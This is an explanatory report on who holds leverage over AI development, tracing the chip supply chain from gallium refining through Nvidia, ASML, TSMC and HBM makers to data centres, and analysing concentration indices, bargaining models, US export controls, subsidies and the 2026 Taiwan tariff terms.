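# Who has leverage over AI: governments or the firms that control its critical inputs

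## Which inputs AI depends on, and who controls them

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips. The chips, the memory attached to them, the machines that print the chips and the electricity that powers them are critical inputs, meaning that AI development cannot do without them or quickly replace them. Some of these inputs have only one to three suppliers worldwide, and every supplier is subject to some government's laws. Since 2022 the United States, the Netherlands and China have all restricted exports of some part of this supply chain.

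Leverage is the ability to change what another party does by making refusal worse for it than compliance. Several firms and governments might try to use it to change how AI is built. The firms include SK Hynix, the South Korean company that long sold most of the memory for AI chips; Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips; and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print them. The governments include those in Washington, Seoul and Beijing. Whether any of them could make the others comply depends first on what each one controls, which is easiest to see by following a single AI chip from the refinery to a working data centre.

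### From the refinery to the data centre

AI's supply chain begins with refined minerals, and most of that supply falls under Chinese law. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Akimitsu (2026) put China's share of 2025 production at 87 percent for silicon metal, 79 percent for tungsten and 99 percent for primary gallium, a metal used mostly in power and radio chips. Geology explains little of this. Silicon comes from quartz, one of the most common minerals in the earth's crust. Gallium occurs in trace amounts in bauxite, and refiners can recover it while turning the ore into alumina. Western refiners process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese material appeared.

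The next input is the design of accelerators, the chips built for training and running AI models. Nvidia designs most of them but manufactures none. The OECD survey *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* reports estimates that Nvidia supplies over 80 percent of the graphics processors used for AI, and Akimitsu puts its share of accelerators at 86 percent. Nvidia's CUDA software has become the industry standard, which makes it harder for customers to switch to a rival such as AMD. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design accelerators, mainly for their own clouds. China is partly a separate market, where Huawei had an estimated 28 percent of accelerator sales in 2025, compared with Nvidia's 54 percent. The US government has jurisdiction over Nvidia and AMD, as well as Synopsys and Cadence, the leading suppliers of the software engineers use to lay out chips.

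A fab, a factory that makes chips, then prints the design onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require EUV (extreme ultraviolet) lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes the machines. Nikon and Canon, the two other large lithography firms, have not managed to produce an EUV machine, and their existing equipment lacks the precision that accelerators need. EUV lithography is a chokepoint, meaning a step in the supply chain with few suppliers, high barriers to entry and no ready substitute. ASML exports under Dutch licences. It also has suppliers that it could not easily replace, including a subsidiary of Germany's Carl Zeiss that makes its optics. ASML owns 24.9 percent of that subsidiary.

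The most important customer for those machines is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other firms design. It had 72.5 percent of this contract business in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea came second with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 percent, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's share for the most advanced chips was about 90 percent in 2024, and its management said that year that 99 percent of the world's accelerators used its technology. The share of this production located in Taiwan is less certain. Akimitsu uses 92 percent for leading-edge logic, but that figure comes from a 2021 report, written before TSMC's fabs in Arizona opened. In *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), the Taiwanese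 government claims that Taiwan has over 78 percent of all contract chipmaking, including less advanced chips.

An accelerator sits idle if data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory placed right beside the accelerator, is designed to prevent this. Three firms make essentially all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung, both under South Korean law, and Micron, under American law. SK Hynix took 58 percent of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Samsung and Micron took 21 percent each, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). In the second quarter, SK Hynix took 50 percent, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. The brokerage Bernstein used South Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, as Kwon (2026)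 reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*.

Packaging joins the logic chip and the memory into one part. TSMC does roughly 90 percent of advanced packaging, so one company under one government dominates two consecutive steps in production. The US foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or software, so TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix can be subject to US rules as well as their own government's.

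Server makers such as Foxconn and Quanta of Taiwan and Dell and Supermicro of the United States assemble the finished accelerators into racks. Akimitsu gives no market shares for this step, where buyers have more suppliers to choose from. Many of the racks go to the big cloud providers, the three largest of which are American and together hold 63 percent of the cloud market.

AI data centres also need electricity, which nobody controls worldwide but which can run out locally. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection, up from under two years in 2008, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. Grid operators and local regulators hold the leverage here. Data centres used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*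 (Marciniak, 2026). The Irish regulator now requires new ones to bring generation or storage equal to the capacity they request, a rule over which neither the US nor the Chinese government has a say.

### How concentrated each step is

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. With shares $s_i$ in percent,

$$HHI = \sum_i s_i^2$$

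For HBM in the first quarter of 2026 that gives

$$58^2 + 21^2 + 21^2 = 3{,}364 + 441 + 441 = 4{,}246$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives big suppliers extra weight. A pure monopoly scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), that number is about 2.4, even though three firms sell it.

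Akimitsu compared the layers of the AI supply chain on this scale and found that concentration rises upstream, from the finished model toward the raw materials.

| Layer | What the shares count | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | usage by provider on one platform, July 2026 | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud | revenue by firm, 2025 | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 |
| HBM | revenue by firm, 2025 | 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 |
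| Advanced packaging | share by firm, 2025 | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| EUV machines | sole supplier | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |
| Gallium | production by country, 2025 | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

(The HBM figure matches Counterpoint's shares for the last quarter of 2025, which were 57, 22 and 21 percent. Hence the small gap from 4,246.)

The data behind the table vary in quality, and Akimitsu grades each figure for confidence. The mineral production figures are based on US Geological Survey estimates, and the chip and cloud figures come from commercial market trackers. For models, Akimitsu used OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models, as a proxy because nobody measures the whole market. Where a source groups small suppliers together, Akimitsu leaves their combined share unsquared, which makes the index a lower bound. Tracker figures can be unreliable even for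 a closely followed market. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reported Counterpoint's second-quarter figure for the Chinese memory maker CXMT as 7 percent of DRAM, the broad class of working memory that includes HBM, but Counterpoint's own table lists 10 percent.

Part of the rise also comes from a change of unit, because the first rows of the table count firms and the gallium row counts countries. Counted by the nationality of their developers, models score about 5,539, because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. HBM scores 6,682 on the same basis, with 79 percent of first-quarter revenue going to Korean firms and 21 percent to an American one. Concentration by country still rises upstream, but much less steeply than the headline numbers do. Which count to use depends on whose power is in question, since a customer who wants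 a second supplier cares about firms and a government that fears an embargo cares about countries.

A high index does not by itself prove power. Akimitsu concedes that a supplier with a large share may be unable to raise its price if new firms can enter easily or if the buyer is also powerful. HBM buyers are powerful. An analyst at KB Securities expects Nvidia to account for 38 percent of HBM demand in 2027, Google for 37 and AMD for 13, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*. Squaring those three shares gives about 2,980, so buyers would count as highly concentrated too. A memory maker that cut off Nvidia would hurt it badly but would also lose one of its own two largest customers.

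New competitors matter over a longer period. CXMT's share of the DRAM market rose from 4 to 10 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and it plans a second factory in Beijing. It does not yet appear in the HBM figures, but current market shares do not reflect capacity that a competitor is still building.

The index also depends on how narrowly the market is defined. DRAM as a whole scores about 2,807, far below HBM alone, based on third-quarter shares of 38, 29, 21 and 9 percent in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Akimitsu argues that the narrow definition is right wherever the buyer has no substitute. That seems correct for HBM and EUV machines. The argument is weaker for packaging, because the market measured there is "CoWoS", TSMC's name for its own process, and that definition will favour TSMC whatever its rivals can do.

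A low HHI does not prove that suppliers have little leverage. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) describes the model market as highly oligopolistic because entry is so expensive, even though the number of developers at its frontier of price and quality rose from 2 to 8 in three years. Akimitsu's table gives no HHI for electricity, yet a missing grid connection stops a data centre just as missing chips do. Most importantly, the HHI covers only suppliers and leaves out the governments that regulate them. ASML scores 10,000, the maximum, but still needs a Dutch licence to ship its machines abroad.

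### Four things a party might want

Whether a supplier or a government has leverage also depends on what it wants. Four outcomes recur in disputes over AI inputs, and some are much harder to achieve than others.

1. A price. This is the easiest to obtain, since a supplier in a shortage can simply charge more. Samsung's memory chips sold in the first nine months of 2026 at about 3.7 times the previous year's average, as the Korea JoongAng Daily reported. Buyers who pay up may change nothing else about how they build AI.

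2. The location of a factory. Governments want fabs at home, for jobs and for security of supply. TSMC has about 20 under construction around the world and is considering Texas, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). That alone does not establish that anyone forced TSMC's hand, because it also has more orders for advanced chips than it can easily fill.

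3. Denial of supply to a rival. In 2023 China began to require export licences for two chip metals, gallium and germanium, and in 2024 it barred shipments of both to the United States, as Akimitsu recounts. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that a higher price would barely matter; the threat lies in having none. Denial needs more than a large market share. The party that imposes it must also stop resale through third countries and be willing to give up the sales.

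4. A change in the pace of AI, which means making the whole field develop faster or slower. Nobody has yet done this on purpose through the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that it is technically possible: so few fabs, packaging plants, HBM producers and EUV suppliers exist that states could track every new accelerator or, in the worst case, halt production. They have in mind states that have already agreed to do so, and they leave legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles out of their analysis. A halt would also apply only to new chips. By the count they use, the world already has about 20 million advanced AI chips, and those would go on working.

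## How to judge who has leverage over whom

Since the 1940s, economists and political scientists have studied how trade gives one party power over another. They disagree about where that power comes from, and most of their work predates the current fight over chips, but together they cover most of what a reader has to check in a dispute over AI inputs.

### Unequal dependence

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways in which trade makes a country powerful. The supply effect is the strength a country gains directly from its imports, such as raw materials for its army. The influence effect is the influence it gains over partners who would suffer if the trade stopped. If a small country sells most of its exports to a large one, a stoppage may ruin the small country but barely inconvenience the large one. One of the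 book's main cases is Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours.

Hirschman thought one country could come to depend on another without anyone planning it. Germany turned to south-eastern Europe for trade before Hitler took power, because countries on both sides had weak currencies, and whoever governed Germany next could use the dependence that followed. According to the economist Barry Eichengreen, other scholars almost entirely ignored Hirschman's book when it came out, and it has only recently become a founding text of "geoeconomics", the study of how states use economic strength for political ends.

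In his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman came to doubt that the influence effect was as strong as his book had implied. He argued that a dependent country thinks about its dependence all the time and works to escape it, while the dominant country has other concerns.

### Networks and structural power

Hirschman mostly wrote about pairs of countries, whereas *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at networks. A bank, for example, wants to use the messaging service that other banks already use, and each bank that joins makes the service more useful to the next. Networks that grow this way end up with a few hubs that handle most of the traffic, and many of those hubs are in the United States. Businesses built these networks to lower costs, not as weapons, and governments later found that they had legal authority over the hubs.

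A state with authority over a hub can collect information on what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Export licensing lets a government cut off buyers, and it also gives the government a little information because applicants have to name their customers.

To use a hub on its territory as leverage, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's operator. Farrell and Newman compared two networks to show this. In bank messaging, the United States and its allies could both gather information and cut countries off, as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States could gather information alone, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that another state be cut off.

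Farrell and Newman's theory fits some AI inputs more clearly than others. They tested it on bank messaging and the internet, and offer only anecdotal evidence that it extends to supply chains. They also exclude ordinary commodity markets with many suppliers. ASML fits their idea of a hub well. Gallium supply doesn't depend on a network, but gallium isn't an ordinary commodity either, because China produces nearly all of it.

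The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who had written about interdependence since the 1970s, expected networks to develop several hubs and become more balanced over time. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs reinforce themselves over the short to medium term, but allow that the networks may change in the longer term. Much of this disagreement is therefore about timescale. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) objects that Farrell and Newman explain why a state at a hub has leverage, but treat the target's response as a result of its place in the network and leave out its internal politics. This seems a real gap, because two equally dependent governments may respond very differently if one of them faces an election.

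Farrell and Newman built on the work of Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy. Strange distinguished relational power, which is getting someone to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from structural power, which is setting the conditions in which others operate. She located structural power in security, production, finance and knowledge. The FDPR is a good example of structural power, because a foreign chipmaker that uses American tools has to plan around the rule even in years when Washington demands nothing. Nvidia's CUDA software has a similar effect on anyone who wants to sell a rival accelerator.

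In *The Retreat of the State* (1996), Strange argued that a good deal of this power had moved from governments to firms and markets. Many later scholars disagree. Farrell and Newman, for example, give the decisive role to states with jurisdiction over the firms.

### Joining threats together

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) turns some of these ideas into a formal economic model. Its main actor is a dominant state, or hegemon, which gets its power by coordinating threats across separate economic relationships. The model starts from the fact that courts cannot enforce every contract, so suppliers often have to trust a foreign customer. The customer keeps its side of the deal only if it would lose more than it gained by cheating.

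An example with invented numbers shows why joining threats matters. A manufacturer wants to buy on credit from two American suppliers. Cheating the first would gain it 10 and cost it 8 in lost future business, so the first supplier refuses to give it credit. Cheating the second would gain it 5 and cost it 12, so the second supplier sells. Suppose Washington can make both suppliers drop any customer that cheats either one. If the manufacturer is going to cheat, it now does best to cheat both at once, which would gain it 15 and cost it 20. Because it would lose 5 overall, both suppliers can safely sell to it on credit. The manufacturer would also accept American demands costing it up to 5 before cheating became attractive again.

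A hegemon that does this creates value by enabling trade that would not otherwise happen, then takes some of that value for itself. The working-paper version, *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2023), describes the hegemon as a global enforcer that also destroys value by distorting the world economy in its own favour.

The model applies directly to chips. In a set of slides, Maggiori (2026) draws it with the US government, ASML, ASML's American suppliers and Chinese customers such as SMIC. Washington's demand is that ASML stop selling to China, and its threat is to impose the FDPR. Maggiori then defines two kinds of power. Micro power is the most that the hegemon can demand before the target would rather refuse:

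$$\text{micro power} = V_{\text{threat not carried out}} - V_{\text{threat carried out}}$$

where $V$ is what the target's business is worth to it. Macro power comes from the gap between what an action costs the target and what it is worth to the hegemon. Giving up Chinese customers costs ASML some profit. To Washington, a slower Chinese chip industry may be worth far more than that profit, so even a modest amount of micro power could buy a large result.

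In a talk on the model, Maggiori notes that a hegemon can also strengthen a threat by pressuring other countries to join the punishment. The model has only one hegemon, but at least two governments in AI's supply chain can make such threats.

### Why a high price is different from a cutoff

A supplier that controls an input can charge more for it or withhold it. How much a higher price hurts depends on the input's share of the product's total cost. If that share is $s$ and the input's price rises by $p$ percent, then

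$$\text{percentage rise in product cost} \approx s \times p$$

Akimitsu derives the same relation from standard cost theory. It is exact if the producer keeps using the same amount of the input, but its result is too high if the producer can use less, as producers often can. Akimitsu cites a US Department of Energy estimate that doubling the price of heavy rare earths would cut the amount used in certain magnets by about 43 percent.

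A hypothetical chip costs \$10,000 to make and sells for \$30,000. A rare metal accounts for \$10 of the cost, or 0.1 percent, and memory for \$3,000, or 30 percent.

| | Metal | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the chip's cost | 0.1% | 30% |
| Price rise | 200% | 50% |
| Rise in the chip's cost | 0.2% (\$20) | 15% (\$1,500) |
| Profit lost per chip if the input is missing | \$20,000 | \$20,000 |
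| Revenue the input's seller gives up per chip | \$10 | \$3,000 |

Tripling the price of the metal costs the chipmaker \$20 a chip, while withholding it costs \$20,000. The seller's own loss, shown in the last row, matters just as much. The metal's seller gives up only \$10 a chip by withholding, while the memory maker would give up \$3,000, so a threat to withhold the metal is much easier to believe. The memory maker has good reason to raise its price and keep selling.

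Gallium is like the metal in this example, and Akimitsu argues that the other minerals in AI hardware are too. Electricity is a partial exception. It is the largest operating cost of running a model, so a rise in its price makes running the model more expensive, but it is a small share of the total cost once hardware is included.

Supply cutoffs are rarely complete. Buyers hold stocks, smugglers get some goods through, and a supplier may cut deliveries by a fifth instead of stopping them. In that case, a buyer with no substitute loses about a fifth of its output once its stocks run out.

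### How a veto changes a bargain

An outside option is what a party gets if no deal is made. Outside options set the price, and a government can change them. In another invented example, a component costs its supplier 10 to make and is worth 100 to a buyer. Another customer would pay the supplier 70, and the buyer could instead get a substitute worth 20 more to it than its price.

1. The supplier won't accept less than 70, because the other customer would pay that much.
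2. The buyer won't pay more than 80. At that price it keeps 100 − 80 = 20, the same as it would get from the substitute.
3. The deal therefore creates a gain of 80 − 70 = 10. If they split it equally, the price is 70 + 5 = 75.
4. Now the supplier's government vetoes the sale to the other customer. With nobody else to sell to, the supplier would accept anything above its cost of 10.
5. The buyer's limit is still 80, so the gain from a deal is 80 − 10 = 70. An equal split gives a price of 10 + 35 = 45.

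The supplier's profit has fallen from 65 to 35, and the buyer's benefit has risen from 25 to 55. The government has moved 30 from the supplier to the buyer without producing anything.

A government may have little reason to do its own firm's customer such a favour. It could gain more by threatening the veto than by using it, because the supplier would accept demands costing up to 30 to avoid the veto. This 30 is Maggiori's micro power. If the government could also block a separate line of business worth 25 to the supplier, it could demand up to 55.

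The equal split is an assumption. If the supplier were more patient and could take 70 percent of the gain, the veto would lower the price by 18, from 77 to 59. The supplier's costs also matter. If it had already spent the 10 to make the component, it would accept any price above zero after the veto, and an equal split would give a price of 40.

In a glut, most of this leverage disappears. Suppose other customers now offer only 15 and rival suppliers sell the same component for 20.

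| | Least the supplier accepts | Most the buyer pays | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage, no veto | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Shortage, veto | 10 | 80 | 45 |
| Glut, no veto | 15 | 20 | 17.50 |
| Glut, veto | 10 | 20 | 15 |

The veto moves only 2.50 in the glut because the supplier has little to lose. So a shortage that strengthens a firm against its customers also gives the firm's own government more to take away.

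The example also helps explain an old objection to Hirschman. In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, Wagner (1988) used bargaining theory to argue that unequal dependence does not by itself produce political influence. In the shortage without a veto, the buyer pays 75 and would lose only 5 by walking away, so the supplier cannot also get it to build a factory at a cost of 20 without lowering the price. To leave the buyer as well off as before, the price would have to drop by 20, to 55. Both sides can gain only if the factory is worth more than 20 to the supplier. So whoever wants influence has to pay for it, and in Wagner's argument this holds whichever side is more dependent.

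Germany's trade in the 1930s gives Wagner some support, since Germany paid above world prices for eastern European exports. Hirschman acknowledged that such subsidies could buy influence but denied that they were necessary. But Wagner's argument assumes two parties with full information. Wagner also concedes that a foreign supplier may have more bargaining power than its market position suggests when supplies are interrupted, especially if officials ration what is left. A severe chip shortage could be such a case.

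### A checklist for any claim of leverage

These theories suggest seven questions to ask when someone claims that a firm or government has leverage over AI.

1. What outcome does the party want? Evidence that a supplier can raise its price is not evidence that it can move a factory or slow down AI. The right comparison is with what would have happened anyway. David Baldwin, whose work on economic statecraft *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* summarises, argued that full compliance almost never happens and is the wrong standard. A partial change may still count as success if the alternatives would have cost more.

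2. What does each side get if there is no deal? For a supplier this means other customers, and for a buyer it means other suppliers, stocks and redesign. It is also worth asking who could take an outside option away, as the government did in the example.

3. Who would be hurt more? Size can mislead here. A loss of \$1 billion may be a bad quarter for one firm and bankruptcy for another. Losses also need counting for the same party that makes the decision, since a government can accept damage that falls mainly on a company's shareholders.

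4. Would the party carry out the threat? A threat that costs little is easier to believe, and so is one the party has carried out before. If following through would destroy the party's own main business, the other side can reasonably call its bluff.

5. What escalation would follow? Escalation means answering pressure with more pressure, in the same trade or in another field such as tariffs or security. A party may win a dispute over one component and lose badly once the other side brings in everything else it controls.

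6. Can the party act as one? "The memory makers" are three competing firms, and competition law restricts what they can agree among themselves. Allied governments may want different things, and so may ministries within a single government. The same question applies to the target, whose internal divisions may make it give in sooner or leave it unable to agree to anything.

7. Over what window? The window is the length of time over which one judges the leverage. It needs comparing with the substitution lag, the time a buyer needs to replace a lost input from other suppliers, new factories or redesign. Small monthly losses can add up within that time. Using leverage can also shorten the lag. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own producers, as Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral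 coalitions*, recounts.

The answers don't add up to a score. A party with excellent outside options has no leverage if nobody believes it will use them.

The Irish rule that new data centres must bring their own generation or storage is an easy test case. The regulator wants to impose a condition on construction. It can manage without more data centres and loses little by refusing a connection, so developers have reason to believe it would refuse. One body makes the decision. A developer's outside option is to build in another country, which may suit a developer that only needs somewhere to train a model, but not one whose customers are in Ireland. The regulator therefore has considerable leverage over data centres that need to be in Ireland, but very little over the pace of AI.

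### The Tony Blair Institute's framework

In April 2026 the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, published a different method in *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026). The method is for middle powers, countries that cannot build every technology themselves and have to decide which dependencies deserve attention. It has three parts: how exposed the country is, how much the technology matters, and whether the government can realistically do anything.

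Each part has four indicators, which analysts score from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high risk) against fixed descriptions. For the time needed to replace a lost technology, a 1 means weeks, a 3 means six to twelve months, and a 5 means many years or never. Analysts also briefly explain each score and say how confident they are. They score feasibility last so they don't confuse an important problem with one they can solve.

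The results lead to one of six responses. Sim and colleagues recommend "managed dependence" for Britain's reliance on American cloud providers, because they see no realistic way to replace those providers. They recommend "targeted intervention" for Singapore's use of AI models, since Singapore can adapt open models even though it cannot build the most advanced ones. They advise the EU to act on quantum computing before dependence sets in. The other three responses are to leave a dependency to the market, to do nothing, and to hold a chokepoint in reserve as a deterrent.

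Several of the indicators match the checklist, but not all of its questions have an equivalent:

| Checklist question | Closest indicators in the institute's framework |
|---|---|
| Outcome sought | none |
| Outside options | substitutes, supplier concentration, switching costs, alternative supply from allies |
| Who is hurt more | effects on other sectors, military importance (for the dependent country only) |
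| Whether the threat is credible | political alignment of suppliers |
| Escalation | ability to use strengths in other supply chains |
| Acting as one | none |
| Window | time to replace |

The framework is better than the checklist for comparing many dependencies quickly. Its fixed descriptions make disagreements easier to locate, but analysts can still score the same input differently. For example, HBM has three suppliers, which fits the description for a 3 on concentration ("a few key players dominate"). An analyst who looked at countries instead of companies could give it a 5, for a tightly clustered geographic chokepoint, since two of the three are Korean.

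A bigger difference is that the framework mainly measures what a dependent country would suffer. It gives much less attention to whether the other side could withstand the consequences of inflicting that harm. Sim and colleagues also apply the method in reverse to the Netherlands and ASML, asking how exposed other countries are to a Dutch cutoff. They find extreme exposure but list five reasons the Dutch government would struggle to use it: the United States influences Dutch decisions; cutting off a main market could ruin ASML; threats encourage buyers to develop substitutes; the Netherlands relies on the United States for security and finance; and the Dutch government has no established way to get a private company to serve its foreign policy. Most of these reasons have no indicator of their own, so two analysts could agree on all twelve scores and still disagree about whether the Netherlands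 has any leverage it can use.

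## The case that governments have the last word

Every firm in the AI supply chain keeps its factories, staff and bank accounts in some country. The government there can fine it, close its sites, freeze its money or jail its managers. The firm can lobby, sue or threaten to move, but it has no similar powers over the government. People who think governments have the last word therefore think market share matters less than it appears to. ASML's monopoly even makes EUV lithography easier for a government to control, since it only has to give orders to one company.

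The case for governments goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who defined state power as a monopoly over the legitimate use of force. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) contrast this tradition with newer writers such as Ian Bremmer and Vili Lehdonvirta, who think big technology firms now have powers close to a state's. The British East India Company is a precedent for such a firm, since it was private but had its own army and collected taxes. But the British government took over its territories and army in 1858, and no chipmaker has an army. Singh and Reuel take neither side, because they think states and AI firms often make each other stronger.

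Some officials talk as if the question were settled. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, described his chip tariff plan as "if you build here, you don't pay", according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said in November 2026 that "the government now has a bigger role to play than individual firms do", according to The Korea Times' *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme* (2026). Lee meant helping firms with land and infrastructure, not commanding them. Still, if a firm relies on a government for water and power, that government could withhold them.

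### Export licences and goods made abroad

An export licence works in four steps:

1. The government publishes a list of controlled goods, often with technical thresholds, and of the countries or buyers it is worried about.
2. A firm that wants to ship a listed good applies for permission. In the United States it usually applies to the Commerce Department.
3. Officials approve the sale, refuse it, or approve it with conditions.
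4. A firm that ships without permission risks fines, prosecution and the loss of future licences.

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for the fastest AI chips sold to China. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, explains that the first thresholds covered both a chip's computing speed and how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip with slower connections that it could legally sell to China until US officials tightened the thresholds a year later. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, then programmed 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication between chips. Both firms complied with the rule as written but recovered part of the performance it was meant to keep from China.

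Governments can also attach licence conditions that have little to do with the shipment. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have made large American cloud companies keep at least half their computing capacity in the United States, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before it took effect. However, licensing gives a government no leverage over a firm that doesn't want to export, and it can't make foreign customers buy.

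US export law also covers many goods that never pass through the United States. It does this in two ways.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product normally falls under US export controls on China if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. If a European firm sells a \$10 million machine containing \$2 million of these parts, the American share is 20 percent and the controls would not normally apply. In December 2024 the Commerce Department cut the threshold to zero for some chipmaking machines, so a single American chip inside one became enough to bring it under the controls.

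The FDPR instead applies based on the tools and technology used to make a product, so it can cover a chip with no American parts. Gregory Allen, an analyst quoted by ICLE, thought the December 2024 changes to the two rules could cover every chipmaking machine in the world.

The Commerce Department used only part of that authority. As Rhodium Group notes, the department exempted partner countries including Germany, but left South Korea and Singapore subject to the new rules unless they adopted matching controls. The rule was useful partly because the department could offer exemptions from it. Even a foreign firm with no American sites has reason to comply, because it could otherwise lose the American tools and software it uses.

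Citizenship gives the United States another source of leverage. The 2022 controls barred "US persons" from supporting advanced Chinese fabs, and the American toolmakers Lam Research, KLA and Applied Materials immediately withdrew their service engineers. Their foreign competitors had to withdraw only engineers with American passports. The Dutch and Japanese governments later restricted spare parts and upgrades, but in early 2025 they were still refusing to stop their firms from servicing machines already in China. The firms argued that if they stopped, Chinese engineers trained on the equipment would quickly take over the work.

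### Subsidies and public shareholdings

A government can attach conditions to a subsidy that it would struggle to impose by law, especially on a foreign company. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays firms to build fabs in the United States. In return, a recipient must agree not to materially expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, with exceptions for older types of chip, and the government can demand the whole grant back if the recipient breaks that agreement. This condition restricts Samsung and SK Hynix, which have large plants in China, more than it restricts firms with no plans there.

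A firm can always turn down a subsidy, and the sums are modest. TSMC received \$6.6 billion under the CHIPS Act, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. That is about 4 percent of the \$165 billion the company has since committed to its American sites. A grant of that size seems unlikely to have decided the investment alone, though it may have affected the timing.

Governments can also buy shares. In August 2025 Intel announced that the US government would take 9.9 percent of the company for \$8.9 billion, using grants it had awarded to Intel but not yet paid. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it gained a share of any profits but little formal control. Officials may have informal influence over a company they partly own, but that is harder to measure. Owning shares makes some threats less believable, since a government that harms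 the company loses money too.

### Tariffs tied to local production: the Taiwan terms

The legal basis for Lutnick's tariffs is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In January 2026 President Trump used it to impose a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of AI chips. Newsmax's *South Korea Says US Chip Tariff to Have Limited Immediate Impact* (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The proclamation exempted chips for US data centres, which Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* describes as facilities needing over 100 megawatts of new power for AI. It also exempted startups, research and several other uses.

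As a result, the tariff hardly touched AI. Importers brought about \$143.2 billion of processing units into the United States in the first half of 2026 without paying any meaningful amount of it, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). The tariff served mainly as a warning. Two days after the proclamation, Lutnick said Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers that did not commit to more American production might face tariffs of up to 100 percent.

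By then Taiwan already had a deal. Its terms appear in the US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*. Taiwanese firms would invest at least \$250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan would provide another \$250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, the United States would cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent. Chipmakers building plants in America could also import up to 2.5 times their planned capacity tariff-free during construction, and 1.5 times their new capacity afterwards.

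For a firm building a fab that can process 100,000 wafers a year, that means:

| Wafers a year | During construction | After completion |
|---|---|---|
| Made in the new US fab | 0 | 100,000 |
| Imported free of tariff | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| Total the firm can sell in the US without tariff | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Share of that total made in the US | 0% | 40% |

The total stays the same, so each wafer from the new fab simply replaces an imported one. The 40 percent in the last row also explains a number that has caused some confusion. Lutnick claimed that Taiwan had agreed to move as much as 40 percent of its chipmaking capacity to America, as Korea JoongAng Daily reported. The Commerce Department's summary of the deal contains no such commitment. But suppose a firm has a share $f$ of its capacity in the United States and sends everything it makes in Taiwan to American buyers. To avoid tariffs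 altogether it needs

$$1.5f \ge 1 - f, \quad \text{so} \quad f \ge 0.4$$

A Bernstein analyst also reached 40 percent for TSMC, according to The Decoder. A firm that sold only half of its Taiwanese output to America would need 25 percent, because $1.5f$ would then have to cover $0.5(1 - f)$.

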